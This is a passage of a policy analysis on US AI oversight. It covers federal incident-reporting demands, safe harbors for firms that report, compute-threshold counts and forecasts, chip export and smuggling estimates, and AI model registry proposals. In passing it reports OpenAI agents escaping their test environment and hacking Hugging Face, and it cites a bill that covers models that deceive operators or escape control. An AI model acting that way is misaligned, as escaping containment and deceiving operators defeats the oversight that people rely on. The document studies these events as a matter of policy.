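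At the time, the administration was stressing the companies' legal responsibility. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position that the government would not be a liability shield for AI labs. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

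Anthropic's disclosures about the visa applications and other incidents prompted the task force's first action. On 9 October it announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, a process it called "not optional." Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

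The demand had no obvious legal force. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. It also left "incidents" undefined, so a company could not tell whether it had to report an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took on designing a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

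The voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the next day was more precise. According to Hoefer, it separates control incidents from cases in which an outsider tricks a model into misbehaving. It defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and it sets up channels for reporting both. The visa applications look very much like a control incident. For a few weeks, the federal government's mandatory-sounding demand lacked a definition, and no one was required to follow the guidance that supplied one.

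Companies had another reason to hesitate. The task force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the FTC can pursue a company for misrepresenting the safety of its products. Companies were also told in the October statement to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. A developer that reported a failure to the task force would be telling the head of an agency that could take it to court. Coglianese and colleagues' advice to think about every agency that might see a filing applies directly here.

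It is hard to tell whether the demand produced any reports, because AI companies were already publishing more accounts of their models' misbehavior in the weeks before it. Federal testers may also learn about some models before release, under a voluntary testing framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the framework.

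### The turn toward leniency

The task force met again on 12 November. An anonymous official described the meeting in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Task force officials told agencies that their standards for acting against companies over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The officials suggested limiting companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer. The article called this a reversal, since the task force had threatened unspecified consequences a month earlier.

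Accounts differ about whom the leniency is for. 金融界 says it is meant to encourage AI developers to report major incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) cites Reuters as saying the meeting covered standards for AI developers and ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said the leniency was for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. According to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), CSIS reported that the task force had urged agencies to give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also wanted clearer and less repetitive reporting requirements.

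A hospital that reports a break-in by somebody else's AI agent is a victim, and few people would object to treating it leniently. OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face breach was closer to that of a company reporting harm it had caused. If the leniency covers only victims, October's threat to developers still stands and there was no reversal.

The Korean news article *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 7 December that the US administration planned to send agencies a presidential memorandum on a safe harbor for reporting cyber threats. Agencies would have to review their policies so that they could limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities or incidents to repair or prevent damage. The memorandum would cover incidents that no current law requires companies to disclose, which include nearly every AI breakout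 of 2026. An official said companies would still be responsible for cleaning up after an incident and preventing a repeat. Agencies would have 12 months to act.

The memorandum is meant to extend the protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 law that partly shields companies that give the federal government information about cyber threats through set procedures. The law lapsed for a time in 2025, and its latest extension was due to expire on 11 December 2026. In November, Constantin (2026) pointed out the approaching deadline in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. A company considering a voluntary report that month could not be sure that the main legal protection for it would still be in force after 11 December.

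Congress might be less lenient. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies over hacks by their agents and to push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. Federal policy had already moved from threats to leniency in about five weeks. A developer has to consider who might read its report several years from now, so a 12-month promise may not reassure it much.

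### The dispute over safe harbors

Hoefer explains that a company might want protection because a useful incident report describes what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove: what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Without protection, a company's lawyers have a strong reason to make the report short and vague. When the Environmental Protection Agency waived its penalties, companies handed over 11,000 old chemical studies, which suggests that a promise of leniency can bring in a lot of information.

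The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, opposes limits on liability. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by EPIC's director Alan Butler, appeared on 13 November, the day after the task force met. It criticizes a different proposal, a Senate telecommunications security bill that would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. Butler argues that the bill is dangerous because AI systems are finding software vulnerabilities at an alarming pace, and limiting liability now could worsen the problem. The same concern applies to AI developers, since a company that faces no consequences for a breach has less reason to prevent one.

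The invented figures for Saltmarsh help show where the two sides disagree. At the start, filing costs it $10.2 million, of which s is $10 million, and hiding costs an average of $4.4 million. Suppose $4 million of s comes from federal agencies, $4 million from states and private lawsuits, and $2 million from damage to the company's reputation.

| $ millions | File | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10.2 | 4.4 |
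| Federal agencies go easy on companies that report | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| States and private plaintiffs must do so too | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Everyone gets the same protection, whether or not they report | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Federal leniency alone doesn't persuade Saltmarsh to file. It would file if the protection also bound states and private plaintiffs, but EPIC objects to that kind of limit on state enforcement. The last design, a general limit on liability that also covers companies that stay silent, is the worst. Filing would carry little legal risk, but staying silent would carry even less, so the government would weaken the penalty for carelessness and get no reports in return.

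EPIC's objection therefore applies more strongly to general limits on liability than to protection that a company gets only by reporting. The federal advice, as CSIS describes it, involves the second kind. A careful version might protect only the contents of the report, require the company to preserve its logs, and let victims sue using evidence they find elsewhere. It might also exclude reports sent after a journalist has started asking questions, since the government would have learned about those incidents anyway.

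It is also unclear how much liability AI developers face. Fischer and Presta write that companies are mostly not liable when their AI agents hack someone, because the main federal computer crime law requires proof of intentional access. Merken and Scarcella are less sure, since prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. If Fischer and Presta are right, a safe harbor protects developers from a fairly small risk, and fear of stricter rules or a damaged reputation would be a bigger reason for not reporting. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot therefore seems wise. A one-year trial in one agency would show whether companies report more when the legal threat is gone.

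## Estimates of how much AI development thresholds and chip licenses cover

The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of "between zero and 15" companies is the closest thing to an official American count of frontier developers. Outsiders have produced better figures by estimating training compute from company statements, chip purchases and test scores. Their work also shows which kinds of development a government would miss even if every company obeyed the law.

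### Models above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists 33 models whose training probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law. Twelve developers made them. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. The rest come from Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection, Nvidia, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list stops in mid-2025, and no comparable count for 2026 seems to be public.

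Only two of the 33 models have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also said that only a few models were above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major companies to cross it soon.

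These counts are rough because developers often don't disclose enough to calculate compute directly. For some models, Epoch estimates compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute was already known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% range 1.1 to 5.0). Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

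Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and for eight models it gives no compute figure. It also names 22 more models that it thinks are under 10^25 but can't rule out. If all 22 were over, the total would be 55. Across its wider database, Epoch considers its "confident" figures accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within 10 and "speculative" ones to within 30. The true figure behind a speculative estimate of 10^26 could therefore be from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

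The list includes only publicly known models, so it leaves out any that a company trained and used only internally. A large developer can have enough computing power to train many such models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s in 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip about as fast as the ones Saltmarsh, the invented developer, rents). One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's. Some of that power serves customers and some goes to experiments, so an outsider can't tell from a company's chip count how many large models it has trained.

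### Forecasts to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would pass each threshold. The table gives the median forecast for the running total at the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
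| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Their method starts with all the computing power that the world uses for AI. They took estimates of its yearly growth from two sources, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and gave the lower one three times as much weight, for an average of 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that.

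The last step divides the training compute among models. Suppose the total is 10^27 operations in one year and the largest model takes 20% of it, or 2 × 10^26. In past years, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The program therefore creates models of random size between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations until it has used about 9 × 10^26 operations, and then does the same for smaller models. Kumar and Manning ran this simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the largest model's share.

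The true counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within the model's 90% ranges, but much of the data behind the model came from those same years, which makes this a weaker test. The split between training and other uses is also uncertain. Kumar and Manning used a training share of 40%, taken from one analysis, while another analysis put the 2024 share at 90%.

The forecast has held up so far, though the evidence is thin. Epoch's list had reached 33 models by mid-2025, just above the bottom of the range forecast for the end of that year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which would fit the forecast of 77. Growth in the largest training runs looks slower. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest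 known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The median forecast is two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026. None is publicly known, although zero is within the forecast range.

One possible reason is that developers have found better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting a lot of compute into experiments that make training more efficient. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Another possible reason is that companies have trained larger models without disclosing their size.

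A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious scenario gives 10 for 2027, and its aggressive scenario gives 80. The forecast counts a model and the later versions built on it as one, so an office that required a filing for every version would receive more filings than these figures.

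None of these totals is the number of models the law covers. For example, EU duties don't apply to a model that nobody offers in the EU, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may have duties too. But the forecasts suggest how a regulator's work will grow. The median forecast for the 10^26 threshold implies 34 new models in 2028, several times the number publicly known in 2025.

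Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year (90% range: 6 to 35). But to set it, officials would need to know the size of the largest run, which is one of the things they want to learn from the filings.

### How a capable model stays under a compute threshold

CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, warned that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. A developer using now-standard methods can fall below the threshold without trying to avoid it.

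The clearest examples are training methods that use less compute. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in a training run as six times the number of tokens (fragments of words) times the number of parameters the model uses to process each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

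6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro's training compute is 3% under the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduced a smaller model that uses up to 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. That comes to about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, less than half of V4-Pro's total and about one twenty-third of the compute that would trigger a filing in New York. Before the final stages of training, the smaller model's knowledge, reasoning and coding were about as good as V4-Pro's. The finished model matched leading closed models on several standard tests of AI agents, but did worse on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

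Both figures cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The rule of thumb also leaves out some operations, so the true totals are higher. This could bring V4-Pro under the EU's duty to notify, because the later training stages would need to add only about 3% to put it over the threshold.

Which training stages count matters even more for a company that starts with someone else's model. *Thomson* (2026), published in August, adds up the stages of its developer's own training and reaches 4.6 × 10^23 operations for the larger of two models, well under the EU threshold. Much of that went into continued pre-training, which is further training of an already trained model. The total would be larger under a rule that also counted the compute used to train the starting model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best downloadable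 models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. A company that starts from one of these downloadable models can get fairly close to the frontier with little compute of its own.

The total calculated in *Thomson* also depends heavily on how busy the chips are assumed to have been. Using measured rates gave more than twice the total that assuming 30% throughout did. The developer also calculated the most its chips could have done, 7.1 × 10^23, which was still far below the threshold. Officials could ask for this upper limit first, because if it is below the threshold, they don't need to know how busy the chips were. They would still be relying on the company's word for the number of chips and the dates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the rules it reviews has an independent technical way to check reported compute.

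Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to get more ability from less compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1, its much larger reasoning model. The small models gained some of R1's skill at mathematics and coding with a tiny fraction of the compute. New York's definition doesn't clearly count the compute used to train the model that helped produce the examples.

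A developer can also use more compute after training, when someone runs the model. If a model solves a hard problem once in ten tries, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a program that can check the answers can pick out a correct one. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. That hundredfold saving is a possibility rather than a measured average, and it will be smaller when answers are hard to check. Neither the EU's threshold nor the repealed American order counts compute used when the model runs.

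OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model of this kind. Epoch didn't try to infer its training compute from its test scores, because extra computation at the time of use had raised those scores. Epoch still thinks o1 probably passed 10^25, because OpenAI likely built it on a large existing model. Extra computation at the time of use makes the threshold a worse guide to ability, but a model that relies on it may still exceed the threshold.

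A model under the threshold can also be risky for reasons unrelated to its size. The Carnegie Endowment noted that California's threshold would not have captured DeepSeek's models, which US government testers found far easier to hijack than similar American ones. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must report every year on whether the state's definitions are still appropriate.

### Who the revenue test leaves out

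The $500 million revenue test in the three state laws was partly meant to spare smaller developers. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists lighter duties for smaller developers among the changes to the bill.

The test also misses research start-ups that have investors but no sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $2 billion in April 2025 without a product on sale. The company had not disclosed its training compute, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it would count as a frontier developer. A university or government laboratory with no sales would also fall outside the test.

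The test uses the previous year's revenue, so it covers fast-growing companies only after a delay. If a developer's revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it doesn't become "large" until January 2028. Brookings also reports a concern that companies will structure their operations to stay below the revenue threshold. That seems less likely to matter, since the laws count affiliates' revenue and few companies would turn away customers to avoid filing a short form.

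### What chip licenses reveal

Chip sales could help officials find developers that don't file reports. An export license application for controlled AI chips lists the seller, the buyer, any middlemen and the final user, along with the chips' type, number, value and intended use. Officials learn about the hardware before anyone trains a model on it, and from a seller that has less reason than the developer to hide the project.

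American buyers don't need an export license, however, so export license records don't cover a data center in Texas. The records also cover only chips, so they don't show whether a buyer is using 30,000 of them to train one frontier model or to answer millions of customers' questions.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have given officials much more information. It required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Companies that wanted standing permission to build large data centers abroad would have had to describe their ownership, sites and security, and later report on the chips they held. The rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Together, these filings would have given officials a nearly complete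 list of large computing sites outside the United States. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before most companies had to comply, so officials never received most of this information.

Nothing with the same worldwide reach seems to have replaced it by late 2026. The government still had its older license requirements for China and some other countries. In January 2026 it also began to consider sales of certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, and capped them at half the volume sold to American customers. Officials need figures for both countries to check that cap, so they may also learn something about the American market.

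### What smuggling suggests about the gaps

Smuggled chips leave no accurate license record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power, and the top of the range would be more than half.

An H100 running at 40% of its maximum rate for 100 days performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time takes about 29,000 H100s. The smuggled chips would be enough for 23 such runs at once, or between 10 and 55 across the range. A large run needs its chips connected in one place, and many of the smuggled chips went to separate buyers a few hundred at a time. The real number of runs would therefore be much lower, though even one cluster of this size would be a serious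 gap in a government's records.

Epoch reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips mentioned in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each probably handled. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

The first figure depends heavily on the guess about undetected cases. Epoch assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. The total would be eight times as large at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%.

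Two earlier estimates overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (20,000 to 800,000). An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (194,000 to 1.3 million). The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed CNAS's approach to counting sellers. Some of the underlying evidence is also weak. CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

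Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But chemical shipments often show similar gaps for innocent reasons, so this one is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling.

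Counting the chips at their destination may work better. Press reports say that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it took inventory at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court that the missing 50,000 went to China, and they may not have. Still, if a license required the buyer to let someone count the chips a year later, officials would learn whether the original filing was still true.

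### Cloud providers as a second source

Developers often train models on chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers mainly rent their computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s were sold from 2022 through 2025, and that about 9 million of those H100 equivalents are available to rent commercially. The 9 million figure is approximate, partly because the sales data group many buyers under "Other", and it excludes compute that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American laboratories.

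Chinese companies can rent some of this capacity. Epoch's smuggling estimate doesn't include chips outside China that Chinese customers use remotely. American export rules generally allowed such use as of April 2026, subject to sanctions checks and limits on some uses. A Chinese developer could therefore train a large model in another country without smuggling a chip or appearing as a customer on a license. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

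In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. They modeled the proposal on the "know your customer" rules that make banks check who opens an account. Ordinary customers would fall below the threshold and notice no change. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a related rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies, including reports of large training runs, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office a year later.

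The main advantage of having providers report is that officials would deal with only a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's September summary. Providers also have accurate records because they bill by them. Saltmarsh's provider knows that the company rented 40,000 chips for 100 days, and can calculate that those chips performed at most about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. It could report that without looking at Saltmarsh's data or code.

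The provider would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. Heavy use might be a training run, thousands of small experiments or a popular chatbot, and a provider that inspected its customers' work closely enough to be sure would soon lose some of them. Saltmarsh could also rent 20,000 chips from each of two providers and connect them over the internet, or train one stage with each. Neither provider would see a run above 10^26, so officials would have to combine the two reports to detect it. Google trains on chips it owns, so a report on its training would come from Google itself and couldn't serve as an independent check.

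## Expert proposals for AI registries and the objections to them

Chip sellers and cloud providers can tell officials how much computing power a company has, but usually only the developer knows what it built. Registry proposals would require developers to describe each large model to a government office. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) was an early example. Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court, and O'Reilly runs a technology publisher. They wrote that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about these models.

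### What developers would file

Their registry would cover models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A developer would confidentially tell a secure office the model's size, how and on what data it was trained, and what it could do. The developer would keep the model and the data files. Nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model, and officials could remove a model from the register if the developer's filing was inadequate or deceptive. Together, these rules would let officials take a model off the market by judging its filing inadequate, which New York's office can't do under section 1428.

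Hadfield and colleagues also argue that a simple duty to register would separate responsible companies from those that deserve a closer look. That works only if officials have another way to find the companies that don't register. The argument is stronger for frontier AI than for fertilizer, because a company renting 40,000 chips is unlikely to be unaware of the requirement.

Hadfield also worked on the detailed version of the plan, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). It suggests four tests and would register any model that meets one of them. The table applies the tests to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the efficient Chinese model that falls just under the EU threshold.

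| Test | Threshold | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Training data | 10^14 tokens | 3.3 × 10^13 |
| Parameters in use for each token | 10^12 | 4.9 × 10^10 |
| Training compute, if the model also has high-risk training data or abilities | 10^23 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro does not meet the first three thresholds. Its developer would have to register it only if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field, or if someone had shown that the model made it easier to carry out cyberattacks, build chemical weapons or do similar harm. So the fourth test matters most for efficient models, but it depends on evaluations of dangerous abilities, which McKernon and colleagues themselves considered inadequate in 2024.

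Each entry would identify the developer and give the model's size, the compute used to train it (including any later training), the amount and source of its data, its general architecture and hardware, and the security around it. Saltmarsh, the hypothetical developer, would therefore have to report the compute figure that no state asks for. It would also have to share the results of any safety tests it had run, but the registry would not require testing.

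Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline, since American drug companies must register before clinical trials and pesticide makers before manufacturing. They decided against it because early figures would be less reliable and developers never release many of the models they train. That choice looks weaker after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Narayan says most of those agents were copies of an internal research model that the company had not released, which means this registry would not have included it.

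Each entry would cover a family of similar models, and developers would check their entries twice a year. A new version would need a full filing only if it was at least 20% larger than the family's previous best by some measure, such as compute. If Saltmarsh registered a model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, a successor at 1.6 × 10^26 would only have to be listed by name, while one at 1.7 × 10^26 would need a full filing. The wording leaves a gap if officials compare each version with the one before it, because four increases of 19% would double the compute without a full filing. The twice-yearly check should catch this, but up to six months late.

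Another option is to register companies instead of models. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends covering developers because a system's abilities now come from a mix of base models, added software and compute. This would avoid arguments about what counts as a new model, but officials would learn little about the companies' work from a list alone.

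### Making customers check

McKernon and colleagues would fine developers that don't register, but they would rely mainly on customers to enforce registration. Any business using a model above the thresholds would have to verify that the developer had registered it. Only approved officials could see the technical details, but anyone could check on a public website whether a model was registered.

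Suppose a phone maker wants to build Saltmarsh's model into its phones. The company would look up the registration number, and its lawyers would probably make Saltmarsh guarantee the registration in the contract. If Saltmarsh hadn't registered, it could lose the sale, which might cost it far more than New York's fine of $1,000 a day. The government would also need fewer inspectors, because every business customer would have a reason to check.

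The method would work best against a developer that had failed to register. A phone maker can't measure training compute, so it would have no easy way to know that Saltmarsh's model needed registering if Saltmarsh falsely said that its run had stopped at 9.7 × 10^25 operations. A model that a company uses only internally has no customers to check it. Free models that anyone can download raise another problem. If a foreign developer ignored the American registry, an American business using its model would be breaking the law, even though the business had hidden nothing.

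### Who should receive the reports

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers report details of current and planned training runs only to governments. Reports about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and outside experts, with names removed where necessary to protect a company's reputation. Three of the paper's ten authors worked on it while at Google DeepMind.

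A developer would receive these reports only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to file that doesn't depend on punishment. In the starting example, filing costs Saltmarsh $5.8 million more than hiding, so its rivals' reports would have to be worth more than that to change its decision. They might be to a company trying to catch up. The leading developer would be harder to persuade, since its rivals would learn more from its report than it would learn from theirs.

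Under the proposal, developers would also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The deposit would work much like a fine collected in advance. It would still do little about an incident that nobody outside the company could discover.

Narayan's idea of sharing New York's reports through a platform for financial regulators would let more regulators see them without a new statute. If other states accepted the shared reports, a developer might not have to explain the same incident to each of them. But the platform would carry only what New York collects, which doesn't include compute or training dates. Sharing could also make developers more guarded, because more officials might act on the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's office can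 already pass incident reports to the state attorney general.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal reporting bill in June 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers could pose significant risks. Those developers would have seven days to report events such as:

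- a model trying to deceive its operators or escape their control
- a credible attempt to steal model weights
- a model showing that it could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction
- a near miss that only luck prevented from becoming one of these

The maximum penalty would be $2 million per day of violation. If a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders. Moran said the government needed the information to "act quickly" when a system goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

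This bill would cover far more near misses than the state laws do. Saltmarsh would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. It might still argue that it didn't have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face, because the bill excludes some behavior that a company deliberately provokes in a test. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time, with the usual safeguards off. But the agents were not supposed to reach the internet, so a regulator could reply that OpenAI had deliberately provoked the hacking but not the escape.

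The bill would also bar governments from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, or using the information to regulate that company. This protection goes well beyond a safe harbor from penalties and addresses the fear of stricter rules that Coglianese and colleagues described. It is less clear whether Commerce could use several companies' reports to write a rule for the whole industry.

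A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create the first federal registry of large frontier developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says that the list would be public and that companies would have to disclose who ultimately owns them. They would also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of incident would be reportable even if they caused no harm. The New York and Illinois laws also cover four kinds of incident, but only one of them can be a near miss.

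Some proposals focus on AI that helps build its successors, which a compute threshold can easily miss. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). For example, Saltmarsh might report what share of its experiments AI agents designed and ran. Moran's bill also covers models that greatly speed up AI research, but only if they show this ability "when unprompted". That could leave out the ordinary case of an engineer asking an AI to improve a training program.

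OpenAI has proposed that a federal center measure this kind of self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A developer's support suggests that the idea is workable, but OpenAI also stood to gain from the proposal because it would write the state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own.

### Whether agencies can use the filings

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article by Neel Guha and colleagues, warns that agencies may lack the technical staff and institutions to make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work. The Commerce Department's unread encryption filings suggest this worry is reasonable.

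A registry would receive a manageable number of filings. The median forecast in the previous section implies about 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028. If an analyst took three weeks to study each full filing, that would be 102 weeks of work, enough for two or three people. Reviewing two updates a year for all 81 models above the threshold, at a day each, would require less than one more full-time analyst. Near misses could be much more numerous, so the objection is stronger against broad incident reporting than against a registry.

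The harder problem is hiring people who can tell whether a safety test was any good. McKernon and colleagues would keep the work inside government so that officials learn by doing it. They warn against outsourcing it, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the aircraft safety checks that the US government left to Boeing. This is sensible but slow, since officials would still be learning when the first important filings arrived.

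There are some signs that governments are preparing. New York has opened its registration, and in November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In Congress, a House Science Committee (2026) text would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by law, and a U.S. Senate (2026) bill would create an AI risk board within the federal standards agency. Neither institution would be much use for reading filings unless it had enough money to compete for technical staff.

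### Licenses that protect established companies

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable AI. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, objected in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, these licenses kept out competitors and enriched their holders, who used their political power to weaken the public duties that came with the licenses.

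Wheeler also doubted that licensing would stop anyone determined to operate without a license. The FCC once shut down an unlicensed radio station that was only a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He argued that free AI models make "pirate AI" similarly easy.

The comparison with radio doesn't fully apply to a registry. The FCC has to exclude some stations because two on the same frequency interfere with each other, but a registry can list every AI developer. Instead of licensing, Wheeler proposed an agency that would set standards for the effects of AI, whoever makes it, and he noted that President Biden's order had required testing without a license. His argument is therefore a strong objection to using licenses to gather information, but a much weaker one to registration.

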